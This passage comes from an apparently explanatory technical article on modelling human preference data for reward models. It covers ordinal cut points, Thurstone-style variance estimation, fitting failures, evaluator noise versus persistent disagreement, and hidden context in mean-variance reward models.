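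Here ζk is the cut point above level k. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 have seven levels, from −3 to 3, so there are six cut points. The network learns the cut points together with the rewards. In the most successful version, the cut points are symmetric, so "much better" begins as far above zero as "much worse" begins below it. A penalty keeps the cut points small. Without it, a model that placed every training pair in the right interval could always reduce its loss by enlarging all the rewards and cut points.

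The symmetric version had the best average in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, network and benchmark. With Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for the best of three earlier methods. With Mistral-7B, it scored 77.9%, below one of those methods, which scored 80.0%. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact preference level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. With cut points fitted after training, the earlier models at best predicted the exact level 16.1% of the time and came within one level 48.7% of the time.

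They also report that the model made fewer errors on RewardBench than a standard Bradley-Terry model (282 compared with 433) and that its errors were less severe, with the average reward gap in favour of the wrong response falling from 3.83 to 0.50. The smaller gap is harder to interpret, because the penalty on the cut points can shrink the whole reward scale, so part of the reduction may be a change of unit.

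These results show that preference strength helps in learning rewards, but they provide no evidence about item variances. The noise in the formula has the same scale for every pair, so for a given reward gap the model predicts the same mixture of answers, even when evaluators hold strong opinions in both directions. Dividing ζk − (rA − rB) by a standard deviation specific to the pair would remove this restriction, and Zhang and colleagues' model does this with cut points chosen in advance.

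### The same label must mean the same thing

All these methods depend on people using the thresholds in the same way. Cheng and colleagues say that researchers may assume a consensus about what the labels mean, and warn that scales with different labels or numbers of points may have different units. MultiPref offers five answers, with "clearly better" at each end, and HelpSteer2 offers seven. A developer who combines the two datasets cannot assume that "clearly better" in MultiPref matches any particular level in HelpSteer2.

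The meaning of a label such as "much better" can also change from prompt to prompt. Suppose it begins at 1 unit for factual questions and at 2 units for poems. A model with shared cut points will underestimate the spread of differences between poems by half, relative to factual questions. Comparisons alone don't determine the scale for each prompt, and shared cut points fix it only by assumption.

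Learned cut points can correct a distortion that all evaluators share. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted training labels by one level to imitate poor calibration, the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they shifted every label. But a single set of cut points cannot adapt to differences between evaluators. If some people are strict and others lenient, their differences add to the apparent variance of every response, as the moving boundaries do in Torgerson's law.

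Using thresholds and comparisons together can reveal the size of this effect. In the earlier example, two items with true variances of 1 and 4 appeared to have variances of 5 and 8. If each evaluator's strictness shifts both thresholds equally, the shift cancels when that person compares the two items, so the variance of the difference is 1 + 4 = 5. A developer can calculate that variance from the vote and the two means, if the means differ. The variance due to strictness is then (5 + 8 − 5)/2 = 4, and subtracting it from each apparent variance gives the true values.

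The calculation assumes that evaluators' opinions of the two items are otherwise independent. If both items are refusals, the 4 also includes any shared liking or dislike of refusals. An evaluator who fails both may have high standards in general or may object to refusing, and the developer would need that person's judgments of other kinds of response to tell which. Fang and colleagues' training loss does not correct for evaluators' strictness. It uses the same standard deviations for comparisons and anchors, so if the anchor labels came from evaluators of varying strictness, the two parts of the loss would be minimised by different values, and the fitted values would depend partly on λ.

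## How are the variances estimated, and what goes wrong in fitting?

Even when comparisons identify the item variances, an analyst has to estimate them from a limited number of judgments. Psychometricians worked on this problem for decades before anyone trained a mean-variance reward model, and their simulations give a rough idea of how much data is needed. Neural networks add another difficulty, because training can raise or lower a variance for reasons unrelated to disagreement.

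### Estimates by hand

Thurstone described an early method in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932). He gave 250 pupils at a Chicago high school every pair among 13 nationalities and races, and asked which of the two they would rather associate with. Converting the proportions to z-values gives each group a column of values, one for each comparison with another group.

A large spread shrinks all of an item's z-values, so the standard deviation V of its column is small. Thurstone used the Case IV approximation and treated the spreads of the other items as roughly equal, which makes V inversely proportional to 1 + σ. He also set the average spread of the n items to 1. Together these steps give:

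σ = a / V − 1, where a = 2n / Σ(1/V)

For the English, V was 0.426 and a was 0.985, so σ was 1.31. The formula gives an impossible negative estimate of σ whenever V is larger than a.

Thurstone's method is only approximate, even with perfect data. In the earlier A, B, C example, the true standard deviations are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which happen to average 1. His formula gives 2.32, 0.22 and 0.46. It correctly identifies A as the most variable, but it estimates B's standard deviation as about half of C's when the two are equal. The estimated means improve on Case V's because they rank A above B, which Case V failed to do.

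For the pupils' choices, the average gap between predicted and observed proportions fell from 3.6 percentage points under Case V to 2.5 under Case III. Thurstone called the errors in his estimated spreads "undoubtedly large", but thought it probably safe to conclude that the pupils' attitudes varied most towards Jews. That conclusion also depends on the latent values being independent, since the same choices could have arisen if attitudes towards Jews were less correlated with attitudes towards the other groups.

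*A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment* (Burros and Gibson, 1954) removed the assumption that the spreads are nearly equal but kept the general form of Thurstone's Case IV solution.

### Least squares and maximum likelihood

With computers, analysts could search directly for the best-fitting means and spreads. James Arbuckle and John Nugent described a general procedure in 1973, and Yoshio Takane published a maximum-likelihood method for a generalized version of Thurstone's model in 1980.

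A least-squares method starts from the observed z-values and minimises the squared differences between them and the model's z-values. Maximum likelihood starts from the counts. If A beat B in w of n judgments, that pair contributes

w × log Φ(z) + (n − w) × log Φ(−z)

to the log-likelihood, where z is the model's z-value for the pair. The method chooses the means and spreads that make the total as large as possible. Pairs with more judgments automatically count for more, and a unanimous vote causes less trouble. If A wins 20 times out of 20, the observed z-value is infinite and least squares cannot use it. Under maximum likelihood, a model that gives A a 99% chance loses only 0.2 on that pair.

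An item that wins all its comparisons still gets an infinite mean. Cattelan describes two ways to keep the mean finite, a penalty on extreme values and a correction that reduces the bias of the estimates.

Mackay and Chaiy (1982), in *Parameter Estimation for the Thurstone Case III Model*, simulated comparisons from Case III and Case V and found that three fitting criteria differed significantly in how well they recovered the true values. Some later theory avoids estimating the variances by taking the noise as given. For example, Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, derive tight bounds on the error in the means, but they assume a known noise distribution that is the same for every item.

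### Using each person's whole set of answers

Separate proportions leave out which answers came from the same person. Structural equation modelling, a family of methods for inferring unobserved variables from the correlations between observed ones, uses this information. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt show how to fit Case III, Case V and models with correlated latent values this way, using standard software that takes seconds. Each evaluator judges every pair, and the analyst codes each answer as 0 or 1. The fitting has three stages:

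1. The share of evaluators who chose A over B gives a threshold, which is a z-value with its sign reversed.
2. For every two comparisons, the share who gave both answers gives a tetrachoric correlation. This is the correlation between two normal variables that would produce those yes-or-no answers.
3. The software finds the means, variances and covariances whose predicted thresholds and correlations come closest to the estimates.

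Suppose A, B and C have equal means, so evaluators split evenly on every pair. If the latent values are independent and have equal variances, a third of evaluators prefer A to both B and C, and the tetrachoric correlation between these two preferences is 0.5. If A instead has a variance of 4 and the others have 0.25, the share rises to 44.5% and the correlation to 0.94. The proportions for each separate pair are the same in both cases.

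Full maximum likelihood would use even more of the information, but it requires a high-dimensional integral for each evaluator. With seven items, the integral has 21 dimensions. Cattelan mentions a deterministic method for such integrals that handles at most 20 dimensions and is very slow at that size. One compromise is pairwise likelihood, which multiplies the joint probabilities of every two answers from the same evaluator and never needs more than a two-dimensional integral.

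### How many evaluators are enough?

Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández used simulation to test their analysis of 96 students' preferences among six celebrities. They treated the fitted values as the true parameter values, generated 1,000 new samples of 96 students and fitted the model to each. This took 56 seconds. The average estimate of each parameter was within 0.02 of its true value, the standard errors were off by at most 0.01, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 92% to 96% of the time.

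The simulation didn't test whether the method could recover item variances, because the model set them all to one. Low bias means that errors cancel out across many samples, but a single estimate can still be far off. In the real study, the estimated correlation between preferences for Hillary Clinton and the tennis player Jennifer Capriati was −0.56 with a standard error of 0.33, so its 95% interval runs from below −1 to slightly above zero.

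Cattelan's simulations come closer to a test of variances. They include the variance of the difference between each item and a fourth, reference item. This table gives the average estimate over repeated samples of 100 evaluators, with the standard deviation of the estimates in brackets:

| True variance of the difference | Full maximum likelihood | Pairwise likelihood | Three-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
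| 1.5 | 1.53 (0.81) | 1.70 (0.95) | 2.06 (1.64) |
| 3 | 3.01 (1.42) | 3.32 (1.73) | 3.91 (3.25) |
| 4 | 3.98 (1.75) | 4.45 (2.15) | 5.34 (4.48) |

Full maximum likelihood is right on average, but a single study could easily estimate a true variance of 4 as 2 or 6. The three-stage method is much worse, mainly because a few samples produce huge estimates. Its median estimate for the same variance was 4.37. The means were far easier to estimate. For a true mean of 1, the maximum-likelihood estimates had a standard deviation of 0.31. Even in this small problem, the search for the maximum likelihood sometimes stopped at a point that was not a maximum.

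How the model is parameterized can matter as much as the sample size. Maydeu-Olivares first searched directly for the parameters of a seven-item model in which every pair had its own error variance. The estimates varied wildly and many searches never converged. Searching over rescaled parameters and then converting the results gave stable estimates with 500 evaluators, while the direct search needed more than 10,000 to do as well.

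### Bayesian sampling

Gibbs sampling replaces the search for one best answer with a simulation. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data, and then alternates between two steps:

- Given the current means and variances, draw latent values for each evaluator that agree with that person's choices.
- Given those latent values, draw new means and variances.

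The second step is easy because the latent values can now be treated as ordinary measurements. Repeating the steps thousands of times gives a range of plausible values for each variance. *Two-level linear paired comparison models* (Tsai and Böckenholt, 2002) uses a related method, Monte Carlo EM, which also simulates the unobserved quantities but moves towards a single best-fitting set of parameters.

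A prior can keep variances positive and finite, which prevents many of the failures above. It can also hide the fact that the data don't identify a variance, because the sampler still returns a smooth distribution for it, whose shape comes from the prior.

### What training does to a variance

A mean-variance reward model uses one shared network with two output layers to compute each response's mean and spread. A function such as softplus keeps the spread positive.

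Let W be the response the evaluator preferred and L the other one. Write Δ for μW − μL and σ for √(σW² + σL²), the standard deviation of the difference. The loss is −log Φ(Δ/σ). With φ for the normal density and m for the positive ratio φ(Δ/σ) / Φ(Δ/σ), its derivatives are:

- ∂loss/∂Δ = −m / σ
- ∂loss/∂σ = m × Δ / σ²

Training moves Δ and σ in the direction that lowers the loss. This always increases Δ, the lead of the preferred response. It shrinks σ if the model already ranked the preferred response higher (Δ > 0) and increases σ if the model had the order wrong (Δ < 0).

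For example, suppose σ is 1.41 and the model scores one response 1 higher than the other, which implies a 76% chance of winning. The derivative of the negative log-likelihood with respect to σ is 0.20 when the higher-scored response wins and −0.65 when it loses. Each loss therefore pushes σ up about three times as hard as each win pushes it down, and the two effects balance when losses make up 24% of results. With the gap held at 1, σ settles where the predicted win rate matches the actual one.

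The surprises can occur even when evaluators agree. Suppose evaluators are unanimous about every pair, but the model can detect only length, and the longer answer is better in 76% of pairs. If the model scores the longer answer higher by 1, σ again settles at 1.41. All of that spread comes from the model's errors, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

With a soft label p, the share of evaluators who preferred one response, the loss is:

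−p × log Φ(Δ/σ) − (1 − p) × log Φ(−Δ/σ)

Here Δ is that response's lead. The derivative with respect to Δ/σ is zero only when Φ(Δ/σ) = p, so all values of Δ and σ that satisfy Δ/σ = Φ⁻¹(p) fit equally well. For a 60:40 vote, σ can be any positive number as long as Δ = 0.253σ.

The fitted values then depend on where training starts. When Δ and σ are both free, the loss depends only on their ratio, so small training steps move the point (Δ, σ) along a circle around the origin until it reaches the right ratio. On the 60:40 vote, two starting points lead to different values that both predict exactly 60%. Training from Δ = 0 and σ = 1.41 ends at Δ = 0.35 and σ = 1.37, and training from Δ = 0 and σ = 4 ends at Δ = 0.98 and σ = 3.88.

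The division of σ between the two responses is just as arbitrary. If the standard deviations are free parameters, small gradient steps on a single pair multiply both by the same factor, so their ratio keeps its starting value. If the variances are the free parameters, the steps change both by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed. These rules don't hold exactly in a real network, because its weights are shared.

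### Failures and remedies

| Failure | When it happens | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spread collapses to zero | The model's order always matches the labels | A lower bound or a prior | Many estimates may end up at the bound |
| The spread grows without limit | The model's order is often wrong | An upper bound or a prior | The means may still be wrong |
| The result depends on starting values | Several solutions fit equally well | A reference item with a fixed mean and variance | The other items need enough comparisons to link them to it |
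| The result depends on regularisation, the penalty on extreme values | The votes don't determine the variance | Pooling the variances of similar items | Differences within the pool disappear |

The variances can collapse because a σ near zero gives a loss near zero when the predicted order is correct. Softplus keeps σ positive, but training can still push it arbitrarily close to zero.

Runaway growth in σ can sustain itself. When the model ranks a pair wrongly by a margin of 1, raising σ from 1.41 to 10 cuts the loss from 1.43 to 0.78 without correcting the order. The gradient on the means, m/σ, also falls to less than a tenth of its former size. The model then learns little from the pairs it gets wrong, and the large σ may be mistaken for human disagreement. An upper bound on σ limits this effect but does not identify the source of the errors.

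Reward models would need a fixed reference item for every prompt, and even then a single pair would not determine the other response's variance. Fixing more parameters than necessary can produce impossible estimates. In a study of 289 students' preferences among four cars, Maydeu-Olivares set the item variances to one. When he also set the error variance to one, some correlations fell outside the range from −1 to 1. When he estimated the error variance instead, it was 0.13.

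When the data contain no information about the variances, the prior alone determines their estimates. Suppose a developer adds the penalty λ × (log σ)² to the loss for the 60:40 vote. Every σ fits the vote perfectly with a suitable gap, so the penalty alone sets σ to 1, which gives a gap of 0.25. σ stays at 1 even if λ is a thousand times smaller or the developer collects ten thousand more votes on the same pair. A developer can detect the problem by training several times with different starting values and penalties. If the predicted probabilities agree across runs but the variances don't, the variances come from those choices rather than the data.

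Pooling variances reduces the number of parameters, which is why Maydeu-Olivares needed far fewer evaluators when all pairs shared one error variance. A reward model could likewise use one variance for all responses to a prompt, but it would lose any differences in variance between them. Judgments against fixed thresholds preserve these differences by adding information.

### Noise that belongs to the evaluator

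So far, the spread has belonged to the item. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, attach it to the person instead. Each evaluator u has an accuracy γu, and with normal noise:

P(u prefers A to B) = Φ( γu × (μA − μB) / √2 )

An evaluator with an accuracy of 2 has half as much noise as one with an accuracy of 1. A negative accuracy describes someone who tends to choose the worse item. The variance is the same for all items, so this model cannot represent a divisive response, just as Case III cannot represent a careless evaluator.

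The model's loss has no false minima in the means when the accuracies are fixed, or in the accuracies when the means are fixed. It may have some when both vary, so Jin and colleagues alternate between small updates to the means and to the accuracies. They start every accuracy at 1, which assumes that most evaluators are trustworthy. Without some such assumption, the ranking could come out upside down, because reversing the signs of all the means and accuracies fits the data equally well. Doubling every mean and halving every accuracy also changes no prediction, so only the ratios between accuracies are meaningful.

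In their simulations, nine evaluators compared 20 items. When three evaluators had an accuracy of 10, the other six had an accuracy of 0.25, and there were plenty of comparisons, the model put 98% of item pairs in the right order, against 94% for Bradley-Terry. When all nine were equally accurate and comparisons were sparse, the model got 90% right and Bradley-Terry 91%, because the model had more parameters to estimate.

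Jin and colleagues also report better results than existing methods on two real datasets, in which online workers compared the reading difficulty of texts and the populations of countries. Questions about population have right answers, so a worker who disagrees with the consensus is usually mistaken. When people compare chatbot responses, someone with a low or negative accuracy may just have different tastes.

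### How a careless evaluator resembles a divisive item

Many datasets are anonymous or reach the reward model without evaluator identities. Carelessness can then appear as item variance.

Uneven assignment is the simplest way for differences between evaluators to look like differences in variance between items. Suppose A, B and C have equal variances, careful evaluators compare B with C, and a hurried group with half their accuracy judges every pair that includes A. The z-values for A are then half as large as they should be. If an analyst assumes that B and C vary equally, Adams and Messick's formula gives A a variance of 2 × 2² − 1 = 7 times theirs, although nobody disagrees about A more than about B or C. Knowing which evaluator made each judgment would solve the problem only if the groups' comparisons overlapped, for instance if some hurried evaluators had also compared B with C.

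Careless evaluators can distort the variance estimates even under random assignment. Suppose 20% of evaluators choose at random on every pair, so no response can be expected to win more than 90% of the time. Among the careful evaluators, C beats B 69% of the time, A beats C 98% of the time, and A beats B 99% of the time. All three responses again have equal variances. With the random choices mixed in, the win rates become 65%, 88% and 90%. A's lead over B is now barely larger than its lead over C, which is the usual sign that A has a large variance. The same formula gives A a variance about 63 times that of B or C, so A looks by far the most divisive even though careful evaluators agree about it most.

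Jin and colleagues' model can represent these random clickers by giving them an accuracy of zero, which makes every choice a coin toss. They compare it with CrowdBT, an earlier model in which each evaluator reverses answers with a fixed probability, however easy the pair. There, a reversal probability of one half has the same effect. Both models require a record of who made each judgment and enough judgments from each evaluator to estimate their accuracy or reversal probability.

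## What separates disagreement between evaluators from noise within one?

Even a correctly estimated variance can have several causes. A mean-variance reward model could predict a 60:40 vote on the two necklace answers in any of these situations:

| Source of the variance | What lies behind the prediction | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent disagreement | Sixty people always prefer the long answer and forty always prefer the short one | The same people judge the pair again and repeat their answers |
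| Within-evaluator noise | Everyone picks the long answer 60% of the time | The same people judge the pair again and often change their answers |
| Forced answers | Twenty people prefer the long answer, and eighty see no difference and pick at random | Evaluators can answer "no preference" |
| The model's ignorance | The network has met few answers like these, and people might really be unanimous | New votes on this pair, or several networks trained on different samples |

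Thurstone's Case I concerns the second source, while his Case II can mix the first three. The last source comes from the model rather than the evaluators. More training data on similar answers would reduce it, unless the network cannot detect the feature that matters, as with the earlier model that detected only length.

### What an anonymous vote determines

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyze the three sources that lie in the evaluators, without assuming latent values or a normal curve. For a single pair, score a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0. Each evaluator has a lean, which is the average score they would get if they answered the same question endlessly. Someone who picks A nine times in ten and B once has a lean of 0.8. The paper defines three quantities:

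- The aggregate preference, M, is the average lean across evaluators.
- Persistent disagreement, D, is the variance of the lean across evaluators. It is 0 if everyone has the same lean and 1 if two equal camps never waver.
- The non-binary mass, N, is the share of answers that would be neither A nor B if people were free to say so. It includes ties, refusals and pairs that people find impossible to compare.

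When the interface forces a choice, the paper assumes that people with no preference toss a fair coin. A's share of the vote is then (1 + M)/2, so a 60:40 vote gives M = 0.2. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices determine M and nothing else. D and N can be any non-negative numbers that satisfy:

N ≤ 1 − |M| and D ≤ 1 − N − M²

Both limits hold because an evaluator who has no preference in a fraction a of their answers can have a lean of at most 1 − a in either direction. Averaging this over evaluators gives the first limit. The square of the lean is also at most 1 − a, so its average is at most 1 − N. Subtracting M² from that average gives the variance D.

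Every combination within the limits is possible. If all evaluators have the same lean, D is 0. If each person always prefers A, always prefers B or never has a preference, D reaches its maximum. Mixtures of these two populations give every value in between. For the necklace vote, N could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and D anywhere from 0 to 0.96.

An even split leaves the most room, and three very different worlds can produce it:

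| World | D | N | How often one person gives two different answers when asked twice | Who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 0 | 0 | 50% | Nobody |
| Two stable camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | 0% | Nobody |
| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 1 | 50% | Everybody |

A developer might average out the noise in the first world, personalize the model in the second, and ask users for more information in the third. But if two worlds produce the same forced choices, any test based only on those choices is wrong at least half the time in one of them, however many votes it uses.

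It is optimistic to assume that people who see no difference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. If they tend to pick whichever answer comes first, even the estimate of M is distorted.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeated judgments separate the stable camps from the other two worlds. Let p be the probability that an evaluator picks A in a forced choice. If that person answers twice, independently, the answers conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). The two rates of disagreement are therefore:

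- Within one evaluator, on average: 2 × (mean of p − mean of p²).
- Between two different evaluators: 2 × (mean of p − (mean of p)²).

Subtracting the first from the second leaves 2 × (mean of p² − (mean of p)²), which is twice the variance of p. The lean equals 2p − 1, so its variance D is four times the variance of p. This gives the identity that Saravanan and colleagues derive:

disagreement between evaluators − disagreement within one evaluator = D / 2

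If two evaluators disagree 45% of the time, and one evaluator asked twice gives conflicting answers 20% of the time, the gap is 0.25 and D is 0.50. Stable differences between evaluators account for 25 of the 45 percentage points of disagreement, and inconsistency within each evaluator accounts for the other 20.

The identity assumes that the two answers are independent given the person who gave them. People who remember their first answer and repeat it seem more stable than they are, which inflates D, while people who have changed their minds seem noisy. Tsai and Böckenholt, in *On the importance of distinguishing between within- and between-subject effects*, criticize models that treat all of a person's inconsistencies as independent random errors. Their alternative includes variation both between and within people, and lets a person's valuation of an option change systematically from one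 comparison to the next.

### Letting people abstain

Repeating a question can't distinguish a person who wavers between A and B from one who sees a tie and tosses a coin, since both contradict themselves half the time, but adding a "no preference" option can. N is the share of people who choose that option, and M is A's share minus B's share. The option alone can't distinguish people who waver from stable camps that prefer A or B, so measuring wavering, ties and stable disagreement takes both repeated questions and a "no preference" option.

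An abstention rate may understate how many people see no real difference between two items. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) gave consumers pairs of identical chips, orange juices or cookies. Most reported a preference, even though they could answer "no preference".

Food researchers use such placebo pairs to estimate how often people report a preference when none is possible. This baseline has to be accurate. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) found that an earlier test that used this baseline gave too many false positives unless the baseline came from a very large sample.

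Ties are common even for responses that differ substantially. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one that drew on stored information about them and one that did not. The researchers chose pairs with large differences, yet participants answered "about the same" for 148 of 821 pairs (18%). A forced choice would have recorded each of these ties as a preference for one of the two answers.

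### How many judgments does this take?

Saravanan and colleagues base a decision rule on N and D. The developer should ask for more information if N is above a threshold, personalize if N is low and D is above its own threshold, and treat the disagreement as noise if both are low.

The number of judgments needed depends on g, the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold. For k pairs of responses and an error probability of δ, these numbers per pair are enough to choose the right action for all of them:

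| Kind of judgment | Sufficient number | With g = 0.1, one pair and δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous forced choices | (128 / g²) × ln(6k/δ) | 61,280 |
| Repeats by the same evaluator | (32 / g²) × ln(6k/δ) | 15,320 |
| Choices with a "no preference" option | (2 / g²) × ln(6k/δ) | 958 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and far fewer judgments can be enough. In the paper's simulations, g was 0.13, for which the guarantee requires more than 9,000 repeats. With 512 anonymous votes per pair and at most 64 judgments of every other kind, the combined data reliably led to the right action. But the simulated evaluators came directly from the constructions in the proofs, and their repeated answers were independent by design. The experiments check the mathematics and do not test whether real people behave this way.

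In the 45% and 20% example, asking 100 evaluators twice would give an estimate of D with a standard error of about 0.08, if other votes had already established the overall split. Four votes per pair, as in MultiPref, are too few to establish it. With so few votes, the simplest estimate of D would be too low by 0.225 on average, almost half its true value of 0.50. The paper gives a correction for this bias, but the corrected estimate would still be very noisy.

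Estimating the average D for a whole dataset is more realistic. The identity also holds for averages, so a developer could spread a few hundred repeats over many pairs and compare the two average rates of disagreement. That would show how much of the disagreement in the dataset is persistent, but not which responses cause it.

### How often people contradict themselves

Few datasets contain the necessary repeated judgments of the same item by the same evaluator. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 publications on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often evaluators agreed with themselves.

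*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the most direct evidence on chatbot responses. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The remaining 32% may include judgments that changed to "about the same" as well as those that switched to the other response.

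If all of that 32% were reversals, within-evaluator noise would be the larger part of the disagreement. Two evaluators can disagree on a forced choice at most half the time on average, so persistent differences could add at most 18 percentage points, and D could be at most 0.36. But the sample is small, and each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the study did not measure how often people disagree with each other.

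Both rates are available for a different kind of choice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Some pairs appeared twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The study reports stability, which is how often people made their own most frequent choice, rather than how often two of their answers conflicted. If someone makes their usual choice 90% of the time, two of their answers will conflict 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

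Converting the published averages and standard deviations gives these approximate results for the three controversial pairs:

| Overall vote | Stability | Two people disagree | One person's answers conflict | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53:47 | 86% | 50% | 21% | 0.6 |
| 63:37 | 86% | 47% | 22% | 0.5 |
| 72:28 | 88% | 40% | 18% | 0.4 |

Persistent differences between evaluators account for a little over half of the disagreement in each row. For one pair, 99% of choices favored the same patient. People contradicted themselves on that pair about as often as they contradicted each other, so the rare dissenting votes were probably slips.

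Results from labeling tasks are less favorable. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. When deciding whether a text was offensive, two people disagreed 31.7% of the time, and one person's two labels conflicted 25.6% of the time. The identity gives a D of only 0.12, so persistent differences explain about a fifth of the disagreement. In a grammatical task with two possible labels, the rates were 23.8% and 19.5%, so persistent differences again explain about a fifth. The researchers chose texts that earlier evaluators had disagreed about, so these rates may not apply to ordinary texts.

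The persistent share is larger on Thurstone's scale than in votes. If latent values are normal and the vote is evenly split, two answers from the same person conflict with probability arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the persistent share of the variance of the difference between the two items. The 21% conflict rate for the most evenly divided kidney pair gives a ρ of 0.79, so noise would make up about a fifth of the variance. The 32% rate for the chatbot responses gives 0.54, so noise would make up nearly half if every change was a reversal. Noise has a larger effect on votes because even a small fluctuation can reverse the choice of someone who is almost indifferent.

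### Not all inconsistency is random

Some inconsistency is a real change of view. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to the same question about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others varied without a clear pattern. Models fitted to one person's separate sessions also agreed less when the sessions were further apart, so a longer interval between repeats, which reduces the effect of memory, also allows more genuine change.

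Inconsistency can also shift the average judgment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines repeated ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, when the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

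Removing highly inconsistent evaluators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the evaluators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random error around a shared opinion, the two halves should have had similar averages. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

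Evaluators can also give stable answers that differ only because they interpret the criteria differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the comparisons would make this look like persistent disagreement, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it calls for clearer instructions, not a personalized model. They suggest interviewing evaluators about how they understand the criteria.

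Abercrombie and colleagues tried to sort disagreements using the two agreement rates. They expected subjective texts to have low agreement between people but high agreement within each person, and ambiguous texts to have low agreement on both. Two researchers then labeled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relationship with the agreement rates, and the researchers often disagreed with each other, so the experiment did not validate the method.

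### Two camps or many mild opinions?

Even if all the variance is real, persistent disagreement, a mean and a variance don't describe its shape. Imagine that every evaluator values a bland answer at 0 and that nobody ever wavers. They compare it with a bolder answer in two different populations:

- In the first, half the evaluators value the bold answer at 2 and half at −2.
- In the second, their values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

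Both populations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and both split evenly between the two answers. A model that describes each response by a normal mean and variance must therefore represent them identically. But in the second population, 20% of people assign the bold answer a value within half a unit of the bland one's, while nobody in the first does.

Repeated choices don't distinguish a mild but stable preference from a strong one. A person with either gives the same answer every time, so D is 1 in both populations.

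Preference strength does distinguish the two populations. Zhang and colleagues used cut points of 0.5 for a slight preference and 1.5 for a significant one. With those cut points, everyone in the first population has a significant preference, while in the second, 20% report a tie, 35% a slight preference and 45% a significant one.

Pass rates against fixed thresholds also differ between the two populations. With thresholds at −1 and 1, the bold answer's pass rates in the second population are 69% and 31%, and the earlier formula correctly gives a standard deviation of 2. In the first population, both pass rates are 50%, so the z-values are equal and the formula gives an infinite standard deviation instead of 2.

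The shape of the distribution matters to a developer who ranks responses by a low quantile to avoid answers that many people dislike. The mean minus one standard deviation is −2 in both populations. Under the normal model, about 16% of evaluators value the answer that low, but in the population with two camps, half do.

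## Do the variances that reward models learn track human disagreement?

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced their mean-variance model (posted in 2023, published in 2024) to detect hidden context in preference data. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's choices lowers the score of that information, although a minority of users needs it badly.

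### Hidden context and the Borda count

Their main theorem shows that even with hidden context, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their share of wins when people compare all pairs equally often, as it did with the erratic item A. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

The rule's ranking can differ from a ranking by average value. In an example from the paper's proofs, response X has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Y has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and Z has a value of 2 for everyone. X has the highest average (6, against 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z) and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But Y beats Z 90% of the time, so Y has a higher Borda count (its average win rate, counting one half for a response against itself) than X, 0.60 against 0.57.

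Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution, and therefore the same variance, to every response.

No method can always recover the average values from comparisons. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of people and −1 to the other half. The vote is 50:50, but the second response has the higher average. If its values are 1 and −3 instead, the vote is still 50:50, but the second response has the lower average. A mean-variance model has the same limit, because it fits both votes with equal means.

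### What the first models detected

Besides the mean-variance model, Siththaranjan and colleagues built a categorical one. It gives each response a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, so it can represent two groups with opposing preferences. Its loss depends only on which of two values is larger, so the even spacing is a convention, and any variance calculated from the values depends on that convention.

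They first tested both models on artificial data, where each item was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an item was worth its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss made the item worth either twice its number or nothing. The models correctly gave wide distributions to the items above 0.8.

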